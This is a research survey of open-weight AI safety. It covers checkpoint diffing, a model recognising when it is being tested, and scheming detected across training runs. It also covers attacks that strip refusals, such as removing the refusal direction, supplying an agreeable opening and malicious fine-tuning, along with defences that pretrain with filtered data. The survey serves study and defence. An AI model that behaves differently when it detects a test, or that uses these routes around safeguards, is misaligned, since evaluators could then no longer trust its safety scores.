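An auditor could also give both models the same prompts and have a third model describe how their answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) compared this approach with a more specialized one. In the simple method, a language model notes the differences between each pair of answers, the researchers group similar notes, and the language model summarizes each group. The specialized method passes the answers through a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

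Both methods used answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and the researchers checked the proposed differences on 500 new prompts. They measured how often a difference appeared and, when it did, how often it pointed to the right model. The two methods did about equally well on both measures, but the simple one usually gave more general descriptions. For example, the simple method found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, while the specialized method found more of the punctuation that draws them. The researchers confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

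For a Qwen model that gave risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the simple one detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. They correctly detected that its answers were shorter and less detailed, but missed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the prompts gave the model a chance to reveal the assumption, and that no answer stated it. Comparing outputs can uncover a difference that nobody anticipated, but only if some prompt brings it out, so the auditor still needs to choose prompts well.

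The study doesn't settle whether simple comparisons work as well as crosscoders or activation differences, because its specialized method examined the text of the answers, not the audited models' own activations. Kempf and colleagues think access to those activations might have exposed the assumption about gender, but they didn't test this.

### Comparing checkpoints before a release

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes how Anthropic compared checkpoints of the model before release. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a checkpoint saved during post-training, then used it to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated text were among those that grew most. Anthropic also amplified the difference in logits between Claude Sonnet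 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the difference amplified, answers more often included a remark that the scenario looked like a test, and the remark often came earlier in the answer.

Both results suggested that the model had become better at recognizing tests, which could make its safety scores misleading. Anthropic checked this by suppressing features and other directions related to recognizing tests. Misbehavior generally became more common, but never more common than in Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. The final model's scores alone would have shown that its behavior had improved, but not that part of the improvement probably depended on recognizing the test. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy that had grown, but cautioned that its experiments were too limited to rule them out.

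Outside evaluators rarely get to make such comparisons on a company's private models. OpenAI reports that it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. An early checkpoint can be any version from before launch, so the evaluators may not have received a base model, or two checkpoints to compare.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) says that the current practice is to test the final checkpoint, and argues that this won't be enough. Apollo's concern is scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developers. If a model hides its intentions well in both its actions and its reasoning, tests of the final checkpoint will find nothing, but an earlier checkpoint might have shown those intentions openly. Apollo concedes that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that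 nobody has yet seen scheming emerge in the wild. Apollo also plans to carry out training-run assessments, so it has an interest in their becoming standard.

Apollo proposes two ways for outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints. The developer could run the evaluator's tests and return the results, or the evaluator could query the checkpoints directly, which would allow follow-up questions. The main obstacle is that competitors could use large amounts of a model's raw reasoning to train their own models. Apollo suggests keeping the work on the developer's machines and limiting how much data leaves them. The tests could run while training continues, so they wouldn't have to delay a release. Neither arrangement gives the evaluator any weights, so an outsider who wanted to train a crosscoder or examine Δ would need to have the developer run the analysis or work on open-weight models instead.

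## Safeguards tested against people who hold the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave those filters out, so any protection for an open-weight model has to be in the weights themselves. Most developers protect only the tuned model. When they also publish the base model, people can use it without the safeguard, which then protects at most the skills that post-training added.

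### Making refusal survive further training

Two well-known safeguards, TAR and SEAM, try to stop an attacker from fine-tuning refusal away. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains against simulated attacks. At each step, it runs a short harmful fine-tuning attack $a$ on the current weights $\theta$ and measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals. It then adjusts the original weights to reduce

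$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\right] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where the second term preserves ordinary abilities.

SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{benign}}$ be the gradients of the loss on harmful and ordinary answers. A small training step of size $\eta$ toward harmful answers changes the loss on ordinary ones by about

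$$-\eta\, g_{\text{harm}}^{\top}\, g_{\text{benign}}.$$

SEAM trains a model so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers point in opposite directions. Learning to give harmful answers then makes the model's ordinary answers worse.

Both safeguards control what gradient steps do to the model. But a tuned model can already answer many harmful requests, so an attacker may not need to teach it anything. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested both safeguards against two familiar methods that use no gradients: supplying an agreeable opening for the model's reply and removing the refusal direction. The table shows attack success for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as judged by HarmBench's classifier.

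| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Agreeable opening | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
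| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against removal of the refusal direction. TAR did better, but it's unclear by how much. The last column counts a request as broken if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. Elsewhere the paper reports success rates of 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench, instead of 62% and 33%, for what it describes as the same search against TAR. The TAR model also answered 29% of HarmBench requests with no attack, although the abstract puts the starting rates below 10%.

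Counting the best of 96 variants does little to inflate the attack's success rate for SEAM. With only five variants, chosen in advance on other requests, the rate was still between 69% and 95%. Kuo and colleagues also tried including refusal-direction removal in the safeguards' training, which lowered the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%.

### Spreading refusal through the network

A single edit can remove refusal because refusal depends on so little of the network. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) try to make it depend on more of the network with a method called ABS-Align. They first find the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts with nearly the same wording. They switch these neurons off a few at a time, starting with the most important, while training the model with DPO to keep refusing, so the rest of the network has to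 learn to refuse without them. At the end they switch the neurons back on, so the model has both the old mechanism and the new one.

The table shows results before and after this training. The first three result columns give StrongREJECT scores, which run from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer). The last column gives the average success rate across ten kinds of jailbreak prompt.

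| Model | Neuron removal (TwinBreak) | Neuron removal (NeuroStrike) | Refusal direction removed | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 to 0.23 | 0.50 to 0.05 | 0.80 to 0.08 | 42% to 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 to 0.11 | 0.84 to 0.03 | 0.75 to 0.05 | 48% to 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 to 0.33 | 0.79 to 0.37 | 0.57 to 0.30 | 53% to 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 to 0.13 | 0.89 to 0.44 | 0.70 to 0.09 | 69% to 27% |

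ABS-Align uses TwinBreak to choose which neurons to switch off, so the other columns are a better test of whether the protection generalizes. It largely does, though less well for the smaller Llama model. Switching off the right neurons also matters. On Gemma, the same preference training lowered the TwinBreak score only to 0.52 with every neuron left on, and to 0.50 with random neurons switched off.

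Two earlier defenses did worse than ABS-Align on Llama-3-8B. Deep Refusal, which trains specifically against removal of the refusal direction, was nearly as robust to that attack (0.07), but it refused 48% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 1% for ABS-Align. The circuit-breaker method refused only 4% of those prompts but scored 0.79 under NeuroStrike. All three methods had trained on prompts from the collection that supplied this test, so these refusal rates are weak evidence about overcaution on other subjects.

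The researchers also ran TwinBreak for three times as many rounds, which raised its scores to between 0.25 and 0.39. This tests a more persistent attacker, but not one who devises new methods. Fine-tuning attacks, the focus of TAR and SEAM, are outside the paper's scope, so ABS-Align is untested against them. The four starting models are also public, but the paper doesn't consider an attacker who compares a hardened model with its starting model to find what changed.

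Dashtbani and Dmitrienko suggest that developers might build in this kind of refusal during post-training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, from September 2026, gives some idea of how much the choice of method matters. It trained three true base models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, the same fine-tuning with written reasoning before each safety decision, and ORPO, a form of preference training. The table shows how often jailbreak prompts succeeded and how often each model refused harmless prompts.

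| Starting model and measure | Base | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refused | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, jailbreaks | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmless refused | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, jailbreaks | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
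| Qwen3-8B, harmless refused | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

The ORPO version was clearly the most resistant to jailbreaks, but the training method may not be the only reason. The paper describes the training data as matched, yet the two fine-tuned versions were trained on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from a safety collection, while ORPO's 11,179 prompts all seem to come from the safety collection.

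In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal grew gradually through the layers after training on reasoning, but peaked in the middle layers with the other two methods. The paper concludes that no method achieved all three of its goals: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety without a loss of ability, and behavior that developers can correct with small edits. The third goal also carries a risk for open-weight models, because attackers can make small edits too.

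### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the base

Emulated disalignment, stitching, interpolation and distillation all move a tuned model toward its base or past it. If the base never learned a dangerous subject, none of these methods can recover knowledge of it, and neither can downloading the base. Only safeguards that keep the base from learning the subject, applied before or during pretraining, still work after the developer publishes both models.

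In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data, to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a public set of harmless but related questions as a proxy for that knowledge. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two words from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and restored those classified as safe. The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

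The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models that relied on circuit breakers, the strongest post-training safeguard in earlier comparisons. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the filtered subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the usual explanation that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterward.

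O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Their attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, and running it longer would cost little. They expect the training text to be harder to get than the compute, since the benchmark and its documents reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. That argument is weaker for subjects on which good text is easy to find.

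A filtered model can also use knowledge supplied in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about a biology paper well when given its abstract. Adding circuit breakers to these models largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. How much supplying text helps an attacker is debatable, because someone who can find the right document can also read it.

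Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the facts a model needs to explain a laboratory technique appear in relatively few documents, while it can pick up a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests from almost any text. This could explain why their results differ from those of studies that filtered out toxic text, where filtering sometimes made the finished models easier to jailbreak.

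Filtering can also fail because a model can infer the removed information from the text that remains. *Beyond Safe Data* demonstrates this with invented facts about drugs. The filter allowed statements that a drug causes heart failure, which a patient might need to know, but removed every statement about which drug to use to cause heart failure. A small model trained on the filtered text still answered questions of the second kind 30.6% of the time when the start of its answer was supplied, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of harmful outcomes nearly eliminated these answers, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 73% to 54%.

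### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

A developer can also use the removed documents to train against the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, published in November, chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They pretrained models on filtered text, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents they had removed. In simplified form, that step is

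$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; D_{\text{removed}}),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual prediction loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training lowers the loss by subtracting the gradient, whereas this step adds it.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker needed before each model could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The token-level filter hides individual medical words instead of whole documents. RMU, the unlearning method from earlier sections, was applied after pretraining on filtered text.

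| Parameters | Document filter | Token-level filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, the attack needed about 20 times as many tokens against suppression as against filtering alone, and suppression did little harm to performance on general text. This advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models worth attacking are much larger than these. But the attack still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining text. In a longer attack, using up to 0.08% of the pretraining text, the suppressed model ended up no worse at medical questions than one trained with the token-level filter. Suppression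 therefore clearly delayed the recovery, but there is much less evidence that it limited how much the attacker eventually recovered.

These figures are also much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style, whereas the biology questions test facts.

Keeping knowledge out of a model also limits legitimate users, because the same biology can serve medicine or weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges this problem but still considers filtering the safer choice while post-training safeguards remain weak. It adds that a developer could train the knowledge back into a separate version fairly cheaply. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another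 way to get two versions, in which the developer confines the sensitive knowledge to a small set of weights during training and deletes those weights before release. The developer would then have to keep the complete version secret, because comparing it with the public one would show exactly which weights were missing.

### Teaching the base to refuse

Developers can also train the base model to behave safely instead of removing knowledge from it. *Safety Pretraining* rewrites harmful web pages so that they explain the dangers, turns the worst ones into refusals and moral lessons, and marks risky passages with a tag. During generation, a search procedure avoids text likely to lead to that tag. The paper reports that attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4%.

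An attacker who moves a tuned model back toward such a base would find refusals there too. But the knowledge is still in the weights, and someone who runs them can skip the search procedure. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked these models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples could also get past their safeguards.

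*Beyond Safe Data* has a similar limitation. In its artificial world, a model that paused regularly to judge its own text gave forbidden answers 7.6% of the time when the opening of its answer was supplied and 2.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. But the paper assumes that attackers can reach the model only through a company's service. Someone with the weights could delete the model's verdicts as it writes, or make it continue after a verdict of "unsafe".

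### Hiding a product's ancestor

A company that builds a private product on a public model has a different problem, since it can't change what is already public. As described earlier, Tan and colleagues found that suffixes developed on a public model often work on its private descendants. Their defense, PGP-Guard, secretly changes the public weights before the company fine-tunes them. It reorders the hidden units in each feed-forward layer, and in the attention layers it multiplies some weights by random numbers and divides others by the same numbers. For a simple feed-forward layer $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$ and a reordering $P$,

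$$(W_2P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x),$$

so the model gives the same output as before.

On four public models, the defense cut the average success rate of the researchers' strongest transfer attack from 67–89% to 18–31%. The best existing defense for each model left it at 47–67%. Guessing the secret changes didn't help attackers much, since the best of ten guesses averaged 29.9% success.

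It's hard to see why the defense works so well. The altered model answers every prompt exactly as the original does, so before fine-tuning it must have the same weaknesses. Reordering shouldn't matter during fine-tuning either, because standard training methods would produce the same model in a different order. Only the rescaling can change the result of fine-tuning, because it changes how large a given step is relative to each weight. If that is the cause, the defense works because the fine-tuned model behaves differently, and the secrecy adds little. Testing the reordering and the rescaling separately would settle the question.

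The defense doesn't reliably hide which public model a product came from, because the tests described earlier can identify that model from the product's answers. Changes that don't affect the answers don't interfere with these tests, although the later fine-tuning might. Hiding the public model would also give limited protection, since the same transfer attack often worked from the wrong public model too. The defense would protect even less if the company published its weights, because an attacker could then approximate the secret changes, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

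### TamperBench and the missing base model

Researchers who propose a safeguard usually choose the attacks they test it against, which makes results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. Eight of these fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth alters its internal vectors. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search could select a configuration that severely damages the model's general abilities; one attack cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

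Every model failed at least one attack badly, with a worst StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The paper draws three main findings from the results.

Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt, was usually the most damaging attack. One form of it ranked first for 14 of the 21 models, but its average score of 0.84 was barely higher than the 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning.

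Post-training had opposite effects in two model families. After harmful attacks, the tuned Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base 0.84, so an attacker would have done slightly better on this measure by fine-tuning the base, and no safeguard in the tuned model could have prevented that. Other Qwen3 sizes showed a similar pattern. Tuned Llama 3 models usually scored higher than their bases, apparently because they wrote better answers, not because they refused less.

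The existing defenses mostly failed. TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the original, partly because it ignored the requested answer format. Booster cut the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, but was ineffective against the full-strength attack. The benchmark covers safeguards based on refusal, so these results are not evidence against filtering. In smaller tests, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct were about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

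Hossain and colleagues include base models as targets but don't let the attacker use a base model against its tuned version. Neither do Kuo and colleagues or Dashtbani and Dmitrienko. Tan and colleagues give the attacker an ancestor of the target model that already has safety training. The closest tests are by Yang and colleagues and by Sharma and Trivedi, whose attackers used a model's earlier checkpoints against its defensive training. There seems to be no published test of TAR, SEAM or ABS-Align against an attacker who also holds the raw base model.

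## Whether releasing base weights undermines safety claims

What a developer claims about a safeguard determines whether it must withstand someone who also has the base model. A developer who calls a model safe may mean that it refuses harmful requests from ordinary users, that its weights are hard to misuse, that its safeguards resist tampering, that products built on it are robust, or that it lacks dangerous knowledge. Releasing the base model makes some of these claims false and hardly affects others.

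### Five safety claims

Publishing the base weights has almost no effect on ordinary users, because they talk to the tuned model, which refuses just as often whether or not its base is available. Base weights could matter indirectly if an attacker used them to find jailbreak prompts that other people then copied. Checkpoint-GCG shows how that might work, but its experiments started from instruct models, not base models.

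The claim that a model's weights are hard to misuse is usually false if the release includes the base, because base models often answer harmful requests without any attack. But withholding the base would rarely make the claim true, because fine-tuning can easily remove refusals from the tuned weights.

A tamper-resistance claim can be true of the tuned model and still mislead people about the release. Hu and colleagues found, for example, that post-training greatly improved Gemma-3-12B's mathematics but hardly changed its knowledge related to weapons and hacking. A perfect safeguard on the tuned model would keep attackers from using its mathematical skill for harm, but they could get the same hazardous knowledge from the base model. The developer could still claim to protect the skills that post-training added, if the safeguard also held up against an attacker who had both models.

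Little is known about how a public base model affects the safety of products built on it. Chang and colleagues found that tuned models from the same pretraining run fail on nearly the same prompts, so the base model might help an attacker even if the company did all the safety training itself. But nobody seems to have searched for attack prompts on a raw base model and tried them on a product. A product can also have filters and account bans, which a public base model doesn't weaken.

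Whether releasing base weights undermines a claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge depends on when the developer removed that knowledge. If the developer filtered it out of the pretraining data, the base model lacks it too, and outsiders can use the released weights to check. If the developer used unlearning after pretraining, the base model still has the knowledge, so the claim is true only of the unlearned model, not of the release as a whole.

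Filtering pretraining data doesn't guarantee that the safety claim is true, either. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

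### What the safety training was for

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues cheaply removed Llama 2's refusals and argued that Meta should reconsider publishing such models. A critic objected online that they were holding Meta to a standard it had never set. According to the critic, Meta trained the chat model to behave well by default for everyday users, while leaving technical users free to change it. The critic's main evidence was that Meta had published the base weights, which had no safety training, alongside the chat model.

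One of the researchers replied that Meta's paper discussed safety at length, and that Meta had held back a 34-billion-parameter version over safety. The critic thought this was consistent with the same reading, since Meta might withhold a model that didn't yet chat safely out of the box. The critic added that Meta hadn't tested whether fine-tuning could remove the refusals, and surely would have if it had meant them to survive. The researcher accepted the distinction, but said that Meta and others should still consider how cheaply the refusals could be removed.

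The critic was probably right about what Meta meant to claim, but that doesn't settle whether publishing the model was wise. A developer who knows that anyone can remove the refusals needs another reason to think the release is acceptable, such as evidence that the model can't do much harm without them.

*Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, an Interconnects newsletter essay from the same period, reached a similar view by considering liability. It argued that safety training in published weights doesn't stop malicious users but does protect the company from blame, because whoever fine-tuned the refusals away would become responsible for the result. It said Meta also needed the training for its own products and for the cloud companies that offer Llama. The essay still recommended publishing the weights.

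It also predicted that safety training would remain easy to undo as long as that training used thousands of times less compute than pretraining. It said that building safety in during pretraining without making a model less helpful would be a far more astonishing result than another way to remove refusals. O'Brien and colleagues have since come close to this for one area of biology by filtering pretraining data without lowering general test scores, but nobody has done the same for the tendency to refuse.

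Meta's paper on Llama 2 said that open release, done safely, "will be a net benefit to society". Zhou and colleagues disputed this, citing emulated disalignment. They argued that publishing a strong base model together with its safety-tuned version creates a risk of its own, because the attack needs no training and is easy to distribute. They called for critically reconsidering open access, even to safety-trained models.

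Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because on released models they compared the attack only with other methods that need no training. They didn't show that an attacker with both models does better than one who fine-tunes the tuned model. The attack also needs both models, so withholding the tuned one would block it just as well, and the argument gives no reason to withhold the base in particular.

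### Tuned weights, base weights or both

Many people think withholding the base weights gains little when anyone can remove the tuned model's safeguards. The table compares what attackers can get from each set of weights.

| Weights held | What an attacker can get | Main cost | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned only | Most of the tuned model's skills, with few refusals | A short fine-tuning run, or an edit to the weights that needs no training | Knowledge that the developer really removed |
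| Base only | Harmful answers to many requests, and any knowledge the developer removed later | Only the cost of running it, or an instruction-tuning run to make it a usable assistant | Skills from the developer's post-training |
| Both | All of the above, plus attacks that combine the models or search for prompts between them | Running two models at once, or about an hour of GPU time per prompt for a search | Knowledge that the base never had |

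When Lermen and colleagues did their work, attackers had already used the second route by fine-tuning the Llama 2 base model on instruction data that contained no refusals. The resulting assistants refused slightly more often than the chat model with its refusals removed, but still answered most harmful prompts. One of Lermen's colleagues found the modified chat model more helpful and preferred talking to it, but based this on only a handful of conversations.

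The base-only route has probably become less attractive since then, because models now learn much more in post-training. Fine-tuning on a set of instructions was enough to make a passable chatbot in 2023, but it won't reproduce extended reinforcement learning in reasoning and tool use. Removing the refusals from a finished model is much cheaper than reproducing that training. Wallace and colleagues judged that even an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing couldn't reproduce the training of gpt-oss from scratch.

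Having both models mainly helps an attacker where ordinary fine-tuning falls short. If the developer used unlearning, the base model can supply the knowledge that the tuned model lacks, although the attacker would still have to combine it with the tuned model's skills. If the target is a related model on a company's servers, the attacker can't edit its weights, but an early checkpoint may make it easier to search for adversarial prompts. No experiment has shown that adding the base model works better than ordinary fine-tuning for someone who already has the tuned weights and wants a capable model with few refusals.

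### The safety gap

To judge how much the base adds, one first needs to know how much harm the tuned weights allow by themselves. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, the paper behind FAR.AI's software, propose a measure. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as

$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance},$$

where accuracy is its score on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that it agrees to answer. The safety gap is then

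$$E_{\text{safeguards removed}} - E_{\text{as released}}.$$

The researchers measure accuracy and compliance separately because a model may refuse a question that it could answer correctly. For accuracy, they use the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters, which show its most likely answer even if it would have refused. For compliance, they had a language model write 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

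Researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or by removing the refusal direction. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, and the modified ones with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Removing the safeguards therefore adds more danger in larger models, even though most of the released models look about equally safe.

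If a model has an accuracy of 0.85 and its compliance rises from 0.05 to 0.95, $E$ goes from 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of 0.77. A test of the released model alone would show only the first value, 0.04.

A model that knew nothing and guessed at random would have an accuracy of 0.25, so training it to comply with everything would give it an $E$ of 0.25. Compliance and accuracy are also measured on different questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues point out that $E$ will be too high if models know less about the dangerous questions than about the harmless WMDP ones. $E$ doesn't include writing quality, which they measured separately on trivia questions. Fine-tuning lowered writing quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, while removing the refusal direction made little difference.

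The safety gap compares two versions of the tuned model, so it doesn't count what an attacker could do with the base. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* says that the software focuses on chat models and may need changes to work with base models. But the idea is easy to extend. Let $V$ be the highest $E$ that an attacker with a given budget can reach from a set of published models. Publishing the base then adds

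$$V(\text{tuned}, \text{base}) - V(\text{tuned}).$$

The value that the base adds for an attacker can't be negative, because the attacker can ignore the base. In the example above, $V(\text{tuned})$ is at least 0.81. Perfect compliance would raise it only to 0.85, so the base could add at most 0.04 unless it also improved accuracy. This small upper bound is the numerical argument for publishing the base.

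However, the argument depends on the safeguards being weak. Suppose a developer hardens the tuned model so well that an attacker can reach only 0.20 with it, while the base allows 0.40. Publishing the base would then add at least 0.20 and undo most of the benefit of the hardening. The loss from publishing an unprotected base grows as the tuned model's protection improves. Nobody seems to have measured this difference for a real pair of models.

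### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

If removing the safeguards is easy, a developer can instead ask how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI took this approach before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. It wrote in the model card that a rigorous assessment should include a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model. OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices real help to create known biological threats.

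Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system for what they call malicious fine-tuning. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to find errors in laboratory protocols, using public and internal datasets. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small practice system to find a hidden string.

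Testing only the released model isn't enough, as one biology test shows. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss model beat o3, another OpenAI model, by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three, when compared with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. On four other tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold, so it concluded that gpt-oss was too. The cybersecurity training made hardly any difference, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. No version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3 on the cybersecurity tests, and every model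 failed the simulated network attacks unless it got hints.

The comparison with other open models is less conclusive. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of them in biology, but the others hadn't been given the same training, so they could probably be made more dangerous than their scores suggest. Without fine-tuning or browsing, at least one other open model scored close to gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little to the existing risk.

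They also warned about relying on this kind of comparison, because a series of releases could each add only a little and still reach a dangerous level together. That warning matters more now. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026 edition) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so a favorable result for gpt-oss is little reassurance about current releases. The warning also applies to the argument that one more base model makes no difference because similar ones are already public.

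All of the attacks on gpt-oss started from a nearly finished tuned model, which was sensible because OpenAI published no base model. A developer who publishes both a base and a tuned model should also test attacks that start from the base and attacks that use the two together. An attacker might find it easier to teach missing facts to a base, which hasn't yet learned behavior that further pretraining could disrupt. Wallace and colleagues say that further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out could have made their own attack stronger.

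### What evaluation guidance asks for

Most developers of open models have published much less than OpenAI did. As of July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta generally gave no numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models, that Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 had a short section on compliance with harmful requests, and that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations. As far as they could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

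In March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. The paper recommends that developers test models after fine-tuning, steering, editing, pruning and other changes. It also lists attacks, including model merging and distillation, that researchers have not yet studied properly alongside tamper-resistant training. An attacker could use a base model for both, by merging its weights with the tuned model's or using it as a teacher to weaken refusals.

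The paper also raises the question of how to express the strength of a safeguard. Researchers report how many training steps, tokens or examples it survives, but these counts don't directly measure an attacker's effort. Independent tests have found that the best methods last several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning, and even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a release includes the base model, the figure should also reflect the easiest way around the safeguard. When the base already does what the attacker wants, the effort required is close to zero, however many steps the tuned model can withstand.

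Another recommendation is to open access in stages, because a developer can't recall published weights. In 2025 OpenAI was able to withdraw a flawed GPT-4o update by changing what its servers ran, but it couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper appeared. A developer could apply the same reasoning to base weights by publishing the tuned model first, giving the base model to a small group of testers, and publishing the base only after they had tried to use the two together.

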